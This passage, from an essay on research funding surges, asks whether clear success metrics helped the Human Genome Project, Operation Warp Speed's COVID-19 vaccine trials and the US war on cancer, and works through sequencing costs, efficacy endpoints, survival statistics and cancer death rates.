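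In 1994 the NIH had refused to fund Venter's team to use the method on a bacterium, saying it would not work well. The team sequenced the bacterium anyway in 13 months and published all 1.8 million letters. A clear metric had not helped the NIH choose the right project in advance, but it let an outsider quickly prove the NIH wrong. Sceptics then argued, more reasonably, that the human genome was far larger and more repetitive than the bacterium's.

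Collins responded by concentrating money on a few centres and adding an interim goal, a draft covering 90% of the genome. He first aimed for the end of 2001, then moved the date to spring 2000. The public project and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and agreed to call the race a tie. Lambright calls the draft "an arranged finish line" and estimates that the two spent about the same amount on sequencing the human genome between 1998 and 2001.

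Counting base pairs made a race between the public project and Celera possible, but the count could not show who had won. Celera's result was not independent, because it combined its own data with the data the public centres released every day. The race also changed what people counted. Measured by coverage alone, the public draft was nine-tenths complete, which greatly overstated how useful it was for finding genes. It had about 150,000 gaps, and a typical base pair sat in an unbroken stretch of only 81,900 base pairs. The public project kept its original goal and spent three more years on it, and in the finished version the typical stretch was 27.3 million base pairs, 334 times as long.

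Walter Gilbert, a Nobel prize-winning scientist, tried to start a private genome company in the late 1980s but could not raise the money. Investors came in after governments had paid for the maps and much of the technology, and after the years when there were the fewest base pairs to count. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that Celera shows the government could have left the work to business.

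### Agreeing on what "finished" meant

The project defined a finished sequence by three criteria, each partly a matter of convention: how much of the genome it covered, how many errors it contained and how many gaps remained.

The project allowed at most one error per 10,000 letters. Dan Drell, a scientist at the Department of Energy, justified this limit by noting that two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in 1,000, so the sequence should be ten times more accurate than that. Donohue (2026), in *Variations on a Theme*, found in NHGRI's archives that the standard caught on largely because laboratories could meet it at an acceptable cost. Two of the project's own researchers, Maynard Olson and Phil Green, thought it too weak. If each stretch of 10,000 letters has one error in the reference and ten real differences between the reference and a new person's DNA, about one in eleven apparent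 differences will be a mistake in the reference. The laboratories ultimately achieved about one error per 100,000 letters.

The gaps caused more trouble. In 1997 the project's leaders agreed on "no gaps" as a long-term aim, but they declared the project complete with almost 400 left. When they published the full analysis in 2004, 341 remained. Most were small, but nearly 90% of the missing DNA was in 33 gaps in highly repetitive regions that the project had never planned to read. The published sequence had 2.85 billion letters out of an estimated 3.08 billion, or about 93%. The official figure of 99% was also correct, because it left those regions out of the total.

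Simply Forensic's *The first complete, gapless sequence of a human genome* reports that a separate group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, published the first gapless human genome in 2022. The group used newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. Its cell line had no Y chromosome, and researchers completed that chromosome the following year. Donohue argues that the old reference's gaps and assembly errors made it hard for two decades to study rare variants and large rearrangements of DNA. Still, insisting on "no gaps" would have delayed completion until someone invented those machines. Stopping at 93% was sensible, but people had to judge that for themselves, because a count of base pairs only measures how much has been sequenced.

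### The $1,000 genome

In 2003 NHGRI called for technology that could sequence any person's genome for less than $1,000. Its grant programmes paid universities and companies to develop new machines, with $100,000 as an intermediate target. Worth, a business magazine, later put the total at some $220 million and reported that the institute had put money into every sequencer on the market. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand (2026), in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, give these costs for a genome the size of a human's:

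| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2010 | $46,774 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| February 2019 | $989 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

If the cost of sequencing had fallen only as fast as the cost of computing, at the rate known as Moore's law, a genome would still have cost about $78,000 in 2022. The NHGRI figures end that year, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) has no later data either. *Sequencing Costs*, a guide on a personal website, reports that most of the best machines could sequence a billion bases for $3 in August 2025. A human genome requires sequencing about 90 billion bases, for reasons explained below, so it would cost roughly $270 at that price.

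These prices depend on assumptions. Machines make mistakes and read DNA in short pieces, so laboratories read each position several times. NHGRI assumed six readings per position until 2007 and 30 from April 2008, because the new machines produced shorter pieces. As a result, the cost of a genome fell by a factor of about 180,000 between 2001 and 2022, while the cost of reading one letter fell by a factor of about 880,000. Until 2009 the centres mostly sequenced other things, so NHGRI was estimating what a human genome would have cost. It also left out the cost of assembling and interpreting the data. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the $1,000 genome is really "the $1000 alignment", since the machines' output is useful only when a computer lines it up against the reference that the original project paid for.

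The huge fall in cost is not in doubt, but it is harder to say how much of it NHGRI's target caused. Manufacturers had good reason to pursue cheap sequencing anyway, because they could see a large market for it. Between 2012 and early 2015, when Illumina made most of the machines the centres used, the cost barely changed for long stretches. It then dropped by two-thirds when Illumina's next system arrived. The programme is good evidence that a surge can work well with a numerical target, but there is no similar programme without a target to compare it with.

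### Medical promises that nobody could count

People spent $3 billion on the Human Genome Project because they wanted better medicine, so the sequence was a surrogate measure. At the White House in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Nicholas Wade, a journalist whom Lambright quotes, thought doctors might in time correct "perhaps almost all" of the body's defects. Collins and colleagues were more careful in 2003, but they expected researchers to begin explaining the inherited causes of heart disease, diabetes and schizophrenia soon, if funding stayed strong.

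Most such forecasts had no date or number. But in 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted that by 2010 there would be genetic tests for the risk of as many as a dozen common conditions. Companies were selling such tests by then, but many were of little use. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested a score based on 101 genetic variants in about 19,000 women, whom they had followed for a median of 12 years. The score did not improve predictions of heart disease once they took ordinary risk factors into account. Collins acknowledged the same year that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

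By 2025, twenty-five years after the draft, doctors routinely used sequencing to diagnose rare diseases, choose some cancer drugs and screen pregnancies. In 2023 regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's own blood cells to weaken a gene called *BCL11A*. Researchers had linked the gene to the disease's severity by comparing many people's genomes. Such comparisons have now linked more than 70,000 variants to human traits and diseases. However, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand say that most of what geneticists have found about genes and health is still poorly understood. They describe better health as a long-term goal, and say that progress towards it mostly began years after the project ended.

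The medical results are therefore real but later and narrower than politicians suggested, and we can't tell from the sequencing budget how much of them the project caused. NHGRI could tell which laboratory sequenced bases most cheaply, but it had no comparable way to tell which research would turn a sequence into a treatment, so the methods that worked well up to 2003 were of limited help afterwards.

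The best-known attempt to value the whole project is a 2011 report by the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing machines, paid for the report. It estimated that $3.8 billion of federal spending had produced $796 billion in economic output between 1988 and 2010, or $141 for every dollar. Barack Obama rounded the per-dollar figure in his 2013 State of the Union address when he argued for more research, including work to map the human brain.

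Critics objected that Battelle had added up the activity of the genomics industry, its suppliers and their employees, and credited the project with all of it. If the project brought about only a tenth of that activity, the figure falls to about $14. Even that would measure output rather than benefit, because the same scientists and investors would otherwise have produced something else. Battelle also had no comparison group, whereas Kantor and Whalley used one to estimate 30 cents per dollar for NASA contracts. The gap between the two figures is therefore very weak evidence about whether genomes were a better investment than Moon landings.

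## Operation Warp Speed and the vaccine efficacy endpoint

The Human Genome Project counted DNA letters in the hope that better medicine would follow. Vaccine researchers can count how many people fall ill, which is much closer to what people care about. They give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then compare the number of cases in the two groups. That comparison is usually the trial's endpoint, the outcome it is designed to measure.

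On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. The programme's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The first Americans outside the trials got their shots on 14 December 2020, after the fastest vaccine development in history.

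### Six vaccines at once

By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It backed six vaccines that used three technologies. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein, a viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself.

Some of the money paid for development. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Establishes Clear Requirements for COVID-19 Vaccine*, a law firm's briefing, lists early awards of $456 million to Johnson & Johnson and up to $483 million to Moderna. The government spent more on ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked:

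| Vaccine | Technology | First large US order, 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, 100 million doses | 95% efficacy, November 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.53 billion, 100 million doses | 94% efficacy, November 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.0 billion, 100 million doses | 66% efficacy, January 2021 |
| AstraZeneca-Oxford | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion, 300 million doses | 76% efficacy, March 2021; never authorised in the US |
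| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, 100 million doses | 90% efficacy, June 2021; authorised in July 2022 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion, 100 million doses | First version too weak in older adults; never authorised in the US |

These orders totaled 800 million doses, enough for about 450 million people in a country of 330 million, so the government was evidently prepared for some of the vaccines to fail.

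A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production. Under Operation Warp Speed, companies made doses while their trials were still running, and the government took on much of the financial risk. The companies also combined or overlapped some stages of testing. But the Government Accountability Office found that they otherwise largely followed the usual sequence, and every company collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial.

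Backing several vaccines greatly improves the odds that at least one will work. If each of the six had a 40% chance of working, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The real chances were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. If that had been the wrong target, they would probably all have failed.

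### A pass mark set before the results

Buying six vaccines makes sense only if the buyer can later tell which ones work. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, published its standard in *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*. It asked for an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. The interval is the range of efficacy values reasonably compatible with the data, so the second condition stopped a company from passing on a lucky result in a small trial.

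The FDA would not accept antibody levels in place of cases, because nobody yet knew what level protected people. It also recommended a common definition of a case, to make the vaccines easier to compare. Heidt reported in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* that experts disagreed about whether 50% efficacy was too low or too demanding. The threshold was partly a matter of judgement, like the genome project's limit of one error per 10,000 letters, but every company knew it before seeing its results.

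Efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of cases among the vaccinated ÷ rate of cases in the placebo group)

In Pfizer's trial, 8 of about 18,200 vaccinated people developed COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, compared with 162 of about 18,300 people who got the placebo. Because the groups were nearly the same size, efficacy can be estimated from the case counts alone, as 1 − 8/162, or about 95%. In its briefing on the vaccine, FDA (2020) gave a range of 90.3% to 97.6%, far above the required 30%. If the vaccine had been only 30% effective, about 70 of the 170 cases should have been among the vaccinated.

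Moderna's final count was 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of about 94% (1 − 11/185). FDA (2020), the agency's briefing on Moderna, reports 94.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.3% to 96.8%. This result isn't strictly comparable with Pfizer's. Pfizer counted anyone with a positive test and one listed symptom, whereas Moderna required two symptoms unless the patient had a cough, breathing trouble or pneumonia. Moderna also waited a week longer after the second dose before counting cases.

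Both companies planned to analyse their data after a set number of cases, whatever the date. Pfizer's plan allowed early analyses at 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final one at 164. Moderna's final analysis needed 151. This design suits an emergency because the precision of the answer depends mainly on how many people have fallen ill, and a very good vaccine can prove itself with few cases. By a standard approximation, a vaccine with an estimated efficacy of exactly 50% needs about 150 cases before the lower bound clears 30%. With a split of 1 case against 20, the estimate is 95% and the lower bound is already about 69%. (Real trials need somewhat stronger evidence at early analyses, because repeated looks at the data give chance more opportunities to mislead.)

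The standard could also expose failures. *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* reports that an mRNA vaccine from CureVac, a German company outside the programme, reached only 48.2% efficacy. It never reached the market. CureVac's trial ran later, when new variants were spreading, so the difference in efficacy may overstate how inferior its vaccine was to Pfizer's. Still, a funder that had backed all three mRNA vaccines would have known which to drop. Sanofi and GSK found their problem before running a large trial, when weak antibody responses in older adults led them to reformulate their vaccine. Antibody levels were therefore a useful measure of progress, even though the FDA would not approve a vaccine based on them.

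An agreed standard also made it harder for politicians to interfere. In October 2020 the FDA said it expected companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose, which made authorisation before the November election practically impossible. The White House initially objected, but the FDA published the rule, and both companies waited for the data.

### Other reasons the vaccines arrived quickly

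Much of the science existed before the funding surge. Researchers had studied the spike proteins of related coronaviruses after the outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, and by 2017 they knew how to hold the protein in the shape that best provokes an immune response. The review *COVID-19* dates the first successful mRNA vaccine experiment to 1993. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020 and injected the first volunteer in March, two months before Operation Warp Speed began. The programme paid for large trials and factories, but its money can't have sped up a design that was already finished.

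Hussain Lalani and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2023) found that the US government spent $337 million on research behind the mRNA vaccines before the pandemic and $31.6 billion on the vaccines during it, mostly to buy doses. The earlier spending, about 1% of the total, was probably essential. By Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, the programme therefore had a technical core as well as a good measure of success, as Apollo did.

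HIV vaccine trials have an endpoint similar to that of COVID-19 vaccine trials, since researchers can count infections in each group, and funders have spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the search for decades. In 2020 investigators stopped a large South African trial after 129 infections among vaccinated people and 123 in the placebo group, which showed that the vaccine did not work. A clear metric has not been enough to produce an effective vaccine because HIV mutates rapidly and hides in the body's cells, and nobody knows how to make a vaccine that reliably overcomes this.

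High infection rates also helped the trials finish quickly. Pfizer's trial went from 94 cases on 4 November to 170 on 14 November, and Moderna's from 95 to 196 in the two weeks to 21 November. Some of the increase came from participants passing the date when their cases began to count, but the epidemic was also accelerating. The Day's *FDA review confirms safety, efficacy of Pfizer coronavirus vaccine* (2020) quoted a White House task force that called the wave the "most rapid increase in cases" so far. By mid-November Pfizer had counted cases for an average of about six and a half weeks per participant. If people had caught the virus at a tenth of the rate, a trial of the same size would have needed about 15 months. The trials' quick success therefore depended on a severe epidemic, and most research fields have no equivalent that speeds up their results.

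A guaranteed buyer was probably the most important part of the programme for Pfizer, which took no development money from it. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas et al., 2020) lists BioNTech and Pfizer as the trial's funders, though BioNTech also had a large grant from the German government. Under the July 2020 contract, the US government would pay for doses only after the FDA had authorised the vaccine. Pfizer would surely have found customers without that contract, so its effect on speed is uncertain. But guaranteed demand depends partly on measurement. A government can promise to buy a vaccine that works because both sides can agree on who will decide whether it works. Such a contract would be much harder to write for "a better understanding of immunity".

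### What the trials left unmeasured

The endpoint measured only whether vaccinated people were less likely to fall ill over the next few weeks. FDA's briefing on the Pfizer vaccine listed several questions that remained open: how long protection would last, whether the vaccine prevented infections without symptoms, whether vaccinated people would pass on the virus, and how many deaths the vaccine would prevent. The June guidance had allowed companies to use infection itself as the main endpoint. But detecting infections without symptoms means testing tens of thousands of people repeatedly, and neither company chose that endpoint.

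The endpoint also counted a case with a sore throat the same as one that put someone in intensive care. Moderna reported severe cases separately, with 30 in the placebo group and none in the vaccinated group. The trials were too small to detect rare side effects. Regulators learned that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine could cause dangerous blood clots only after millions of people had been vaccinated, and the FDA sharply restricted its use in 2022.

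The FDA wanted companies to follow participants for at least one to two years, if possible. But once the vaccines had met their first endpoint and become available, it was hard to justify leaving the placebo group unprotected. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that vaccinating these volunteers made a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

Moderna's vaccine still had 93.2% efficacy after a median of 5.2 months, according to *A Comprehensive Review on the Current Vaccines and Their Efficacies*. When the Omicron variant spread in England in late 2021, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine were about 66% effective against symptomatic illness after two to four weeks and about 9% effective after 25 weeks. Protection against severe illness fell much less. The 95% figure was correct for the virus and the period in which Pfizer measured it, but many people had assumed the vaccine would stay that effective.

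The programme also had a production target of 300 million doses, which anyone could check by counting. By 31 January 2021 manufacturers had released 63.7 million, about a fifth of the target. As GAO reports the goal, only the first doses had a deadline, so the government could say it had met the deadline while still far short of the total. Deliveries passed 300 million around the end of April.

Operation Warp Speed had money and a clear target, but it could not immediately add factories or trained staff. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The government put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders, sped up visas for foreign engineers and arranged to lend 16 defence staff to two plants as quality inspectors. These bottlenecks limited how much money the programme could use well, and a better measure of vaccine efficacy would not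 have relieved them.

### Treatments had several possible endpoints

Operation Warp Speed also funded COVID-19 treatments, with much less success. A treatment might shorten an illness, keep someone out of hospital or prevent a death, and it can do one of these without the others.

In a US government trial, hospital patients given the antiviral drug remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 for those given a placebo. The investigators had planned to compare patients' condition on day 15, but during the trial, before they saw the results, they changed the endpoint to recovery time. The trial could not show whether the drug saved lives, and a larger World Health Organization trial soon found little or no effect on deaths. The FDA still approved remdesivir for hospital patients in October 2020.

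The government also agreed to pay Eli Lilly $375 million for 300,000 doses of an antibody, bamlanivimab. Lilly's main endpoint was the amount of virus in patients' noses on day 11, a type of surrogate measure that has misled researchers on other diseases. Only the middle of three doses clearly reduced the virus more than the placebo did. The FDA authorised the lowest dose in November 2020, mainly because fewer treated patients than placebo patients had gone to hospital or an emergency room. It withdrew the authorisation five months later, after resistant variants had become common.

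Death within 28 days is about as clear as an endpoint can be, so the lack of a good endpoint doesn't explain all of this. Britain's RECOVERY trial used it and showed by June 2020, three months after starting, that a cheap steroid called dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen. The trial succeeded because it was very large and simple enough for busy hospitals to run. Most treatment researchers could have used the same endpoint but failed to organise large enough trials around it. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA found in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials were in randomised studies large enough to give a useful answer.

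### Project NextGen

In April 2023 the Biden administration announced Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme for longer-lasting antibodies and for vaccines that would protect against more variants and do more to block infection. The 2020 trials had not measured most of these outcomes.

The new vaccines were also harder to test. Several were pills or nasal sprays meant to create immunity in the lining of the airways, and scientists had not agreed what level of this immunity predicted protection. By then nearly everyone had been infected or vaccinated, so the main trials would compare each new vaccine with an existing one in about 10,000 people. That leaves a smaller difference to detect. If a new vaccine led to 30% fewer cases than the old one, the trial would need about 125 cases to show that the two differed at all, whereas 21 were enough in the example of a 95% effective vaccine tested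 against a placebo.

Project NextGen did not last long enough to be a good test of the claim about metrics. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced a different $500 million programme, Generation Gold Standard, which would make vaccines from whole inactivated viruses and planned to start trials of universal flu vaccines in 2026. In August 2025 officials told Vaxart to stop enrolling volunteers in the trial of its vaccine pill, for which Project NextGen had promised up to $453 million. About 5,400 of the planned 10,000 volunteers had joined, and researchers were due to follow them into 2026.

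The same month, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that such vaccines protect poorly against upper airway infections. Many scientists replied that mRNA vaccines had prevented a great many deaths. Kennedy and the scientists were judging the vaccines by different outcomes, infection and death, and the endpoint used to establish efficacy in 2020 measured neither.

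## The US war on cancer and its disputed measures

When the US government began its "war on cancer" in 1971, researchers could count tumours, remissions and deaths, but nobody had settled which of these counts would show whether the effort was succeeding.

### The Moon landing as a model

The campaigners openly copied Apollo. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the 1971 law, traces much of their thinking to a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a Denver doctor. Garb took three lessons from the space programme: money could attract scientific talent, the responsible agency should report directly to the president, and a clear goal helped enormously. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for decades, gave copies of the book to her friends. In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, a committee she had helped form bought a full-page newspaper advertisement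 telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who believed a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into Apollo.

The advertisement suggested conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. In 1970 both houses of Congress passed a resolution adopting that date, with no votes against. Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or the American Cancer Society publicly called this preposterous.

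Nixon also compared the effort to Apollo when he asked for an extra $100 million in January 1971. But a month later he told Congress that the space programme had needed no new theory, whereas medical research still needed breakthroughs, which "often cannot be forced". He still thought cancer research was ready for a large increase in funding. When a senator asked whether an Apollo-sized effort over the previous ten years would have conquered cancer, Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, answered "absolutely no". He said that, judging by what scientists knew in 1971, the money would have gone to the wrong areas.

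The mathematician John D. Cook quotes two of the best-known objections from scientists. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity".

Watson objected less to the money than to how the NCI would spend it. In *To Fight Cancer, Know the Enemy*, Watson (2009) recalls arguing for "pure cancer research" instead of new clinical centres, and losing a seat on the institute's advisory board after two years. By 2009 Watson thought scientists finally understood cancer well enough, and wanted the NCI to aim for drugs that would cure many, if not all, major cancers within a decade. Ten years later, doctors still could not cure most cancers that had spread. It was hard to tell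 when there was enough basic research, even for a scientist who had insisted on doing it first.

Lasker's allies wanted an independent cancer agency modelled on NASA. Medical schools and many researchers opposed it, and the National Cancer Act of December 1971 left the National Cancer Institute (NCI) inside the NIH, with a director appointed by the president. The act (reproduced by the NCI) authorised $400 million for fiscal 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974. Congress provided slightly less. The NCI had received about $233 million in 1971. Its *Historical Budget Information* shows $492 million for 1973, $551 million for 1974 and $815 million for 1977.

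Adjusted for inflation, the 1977 budget was about 2.3 times that of 1971, a substantial surge but far smaller than NASA's fivefold increase in three years. The surge was also temporary, since the budget doubled to $1.66 billion between 1977 and 1990 while prices more than doubled.

### Four deadlines

Politicians and officials have since set several more targets for cancer:

| Target | Who set it | Result |
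|---|---|---|
| "Conquest" of cancer by 1976 | Congress, 1970 | Missed on any reading |
| Halve the death rate between 1980 and 2000 | NCI, mid-1980s | Fell by about 4% |
| End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | NCI director, 2003 | About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015 |
| Halve the death rate in 25 years | President Joe Biden, 2022 | Due in 2047 |

The target for 2000 is the easiest to judge, because it had a baseline, a number and a date. The age-adjusted death rate was about 208 per 100,000 people in 1980, rose to 216 in 1990 and fell to about 200 in 2000. The metric made the failure clear but did little to explain it. The NCI's plan had relied on less smoking, better diets, more screening and better treatment, and a single death rate combines the effects of all four.

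Andrew von Eschenbach, the NCI director who set the target of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, said he meant making cancer something people could live with and did not expect to eliminate the disease. Nobody could have tested the part about suffering, because there is no agreed measure of it. The part about deaths failed by any standard. Biden's first cancer "moonshot", which he led as vice president in 2016, promised a decade's worth of progress in five years, but nobody had defined a year's worth of progress.

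The current target is easier to test, but people describe it in two ways. *Helping a Cancer Moonshot Succeed* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) describes it as halving deaths. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as halving the age-adjusted death rate, which is much easier to achieve when the population is growing and ageing. Between 1991 and 2023, the rate fell by about a third while the number of deaths a year rose from about 515,000 to 613,000.

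To halve in 25 years, the rate must fall by an average of 2.7% a year. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports a fall of 34% from the 1991 peak to 2023, which works out at 1.3% a year. At that pace, the rate would fall by only 28% in 25 years. Even at 2% a year, it would fall by only 40%. Goddard and colleagues also conclude that the country will miss the target unless progress speeds up.

### How earlier diagnosis inflates survival

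Cancer charities and officials often prefer to report five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Seven in ten patients now survive for five years, compared with half in the mid-1970s. Rebecca Siegel of the American Cancer Society called the latest figure a "stunning victory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, January 2026).

Some of this increase could occur without anyone living longer. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose him at 67, he does not count as a five-year survivor. If a screening test finds the same tumour when he is 60, he does count as one, although he still dies at 70 and has spent seven more years as a cancer patient.

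Screening also finds some tumours that would never have caused any trouble. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 survive for five years. If screening adds 67 people with harmless tumours, all of whom survive, the survival rate rises from 50% to 70% (117 out of 167), although 50 people still die. That rise matches the whole improvement in the US survival rate since the 1970s. The real improvement includes many lives saved, but the survival rate alone can't show how many.

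In 2000 Gilbert Welch, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin compared changes in five-year survival with changes in death rates for 20 common types of solid tumour between 1950 and 1995. They found essentially no correlation. Survival tended to rise more for cancers that doctors were diagnosing more often, with a correlation of about 0.5, as one would expect if earlier and extra diagnoses explained much of the increase in survival.

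Survival is still a good measure in a randomised trial, because researchers measure it from the same point for both groups. It can mislead when used to compare patients diagnosed in different decades. Death rates avoid this problem because the calculation doesn't use the date of diagnosis, but they reflect how many people get cancer as well as how well doctors treat it.

### Bailar's case that the country was losing

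John Bailar, a biostatistician who had spent much of his career at the NCI, made the best-known case against the war on cancer. In "Progress against Cancer?" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1986), he and the epidemiologist Elaine Smith argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers combined. That rate had risen between 1950 and 1982, while reported survival had improved. They concluded that the country was losing the war, called 35 years of work focused largely on treatment a "qualified failure", and urged that research shift towards prevention.

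Their critics had three good replies. One was that smoking had caused an epidemic of lung cancer, while death rates from all other cancers combined had been falling. A measure of whether fewer Americans were dying of cancer should include lung cancer. But there is reason to leave it out when judging whether research was producing better treatments, since better treatments for other cancers could be saving lives while smoking pushed up the total death rate.

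Figures ending in 1982 were also almost useless for judging the surge that began in 1972, because a drug discovered in 1975 might take ten years to reach most patients and several more to affect the death rate. The figures were a fairer test of the smaller programmes of the 1950s and 1960s.

The third reply was that death rates ignore how many years a cure adds. They give the same weight to a child cured of leukaemia, who may gain 70 years, as to a 75-year-old who gains ten. In 1988 Lester Breslow and William Cumberland counted the years of life lost to cancer before age 65. Americans lost 1.82 million such years in 1980, but would have lost 2.09 million at 1950 death rates. By this measure, the burden fell by 13% over a period that Bailar and Smith considered a defeat.

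Bailar returned to the subject in 1997 in a paper with Heather Gornik. "Cancer Undefeated" reported that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970, though it had fallen by 1% since 1991. Bailar and Gornik credited most of the recent improvement to changes in how many people got cancer and to earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments "largely disappointing". Barnett Kramer and Richard Klausner of the NCI replied that this was defeatism at a time of real progress.

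The rate has fallen every year since, so Kramer and Klausner were right that the improvement would last. In 2009 Watson wrote that cancer was killing some 200,000 more Americans a year than before the war began. That was also true, because the population had grown and aged. Adjusted for age, the death rate fell by about 9% between 1970 and 2006, so Watson and the NCI's defenders could have reached opposite verdicts from the same death certificates.

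### What brought the death rate down

*Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the American Cancer Society's annual report, says the fall in the US cancer death rate since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths, largely through less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. It still projects about 626,000 cancer deaths in 2026.

Goddard and colleagues tried to divide the credit. They used models of five cancers to estimate how many people would have died by 2020 if care had stayed as it was in 1975 (or 1990 for prostate cancer) and Americans had kept smoking as they did before the Surgeon General's warning of 1964. They then added the improvements in prevention, screening and treatment as these actually spread. In total, the improvements averted an estimated 5.94 million deaths:

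| Cancer | Deaths averted | Prevention and screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

This total is larger than the American Cancer Society's, even though it covers only five cancers. The two estimates are for different years and use different baselines. Goddard and colleagues estimate what would have happened if people had kept smoking heavily, in which case the death rate would have risen well above its actual peak. A count of "deaths averted" always depends on a hypothetical scenario like this.

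The overall split strongly supports Bailar's advice about prevention, but most of that split is due to lung cancer. Without lung cancer, treatment accounts for about 46% of the deaths averted, and for breast cancer it accounts for three-quarters. So "largely disappointing" was too harsh a general verdict on treatment, at least given another quarter-century of evidence.

The figures are rough. When either earlier detection or better drugs could have saved a patient, the study credits treatment. It counts lung cancer treatment only from 2014. The five cancers it covers cause 42% of cancer deaths, and it leaves out leukaemias and lymphomas, where chemotherapy has had some of its best results.

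It is also hard to credit the 1971 surge with most of the progress shown in the table. Tobacco control averted about 3.4 million of the 5.94 million deaths, and the public campaign against smoking was under way seven years before Nixon signed the act. Doctors were also already using the Pap smear, the main test for cervical cancer, by then. The best available success metric eventually improved a great deal, mainly for reasons that had little to do with the search for a cure.

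### Leukaemia in children and in mice

Casadevall and Fang, in *Moonshot Science*, give a different reason for the lack of a cure in the 1970s. They argue that big research programmes succeed when scientists already understand the basic science, as they did for the Moon landing and the atomic bomb, and that they didn't yet understand cancer. The war on cancer lacked both an agreed metric and, for most cancers, adequate science, so its outcome fits both this explanation and the claim about metrics. Stephen Elledge, a Harvard biologist interviewed by Zimmer (2016), adds that a Moon landing is one event, whereas cancer is hundreds of diseases. Results for individual cancers are therefore more informative than totals for all cancers.

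The great success has been in treating acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer. In the early 1960s fewer than one child in ten lived for five years after diagnosis, and now about nine in ten do. Survival is a reliable measure here because doctors don't screen healthy children for leukaemia, and untreated children used to die within months. Death rates from childhood cancer have also fallen sharply.

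Researchers could also learn from a treatment without waiting five years, because tests of a child's blood and bone marrow showed within weeks whether the leukaemia cells had gone. When children relapsed, doctors could see where the disease had returned. It was often in the brain, which most of the drugs barely reached, so doctors added radiation and injections into the spinal fluid. Hospitals also enrolled a large share of patients in successive randomised trials, each testing a change to the best treatment so far. This is close to the steady learning from feedback that Nelson described.

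Yet childhood leukaemia had effective drugs as well as a good measure. Farber had produced short remissions with a drug in the 1940s, and by the mid-1960s doctors had several drugs to combine. Doctors at St. Jude hospital in Memphis cured about half of the children in a trial that began in 1967. According to Rettig, Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, could already cite such cures in February 1971. The surge therefore can't have started this progress, though later funding helped to continue it. Pancreatic cancer has an equally clear measure, since most patients die soon after diagnosis and only about 13% survive for five years. But nobody has found drugs that work nearly as well against it.

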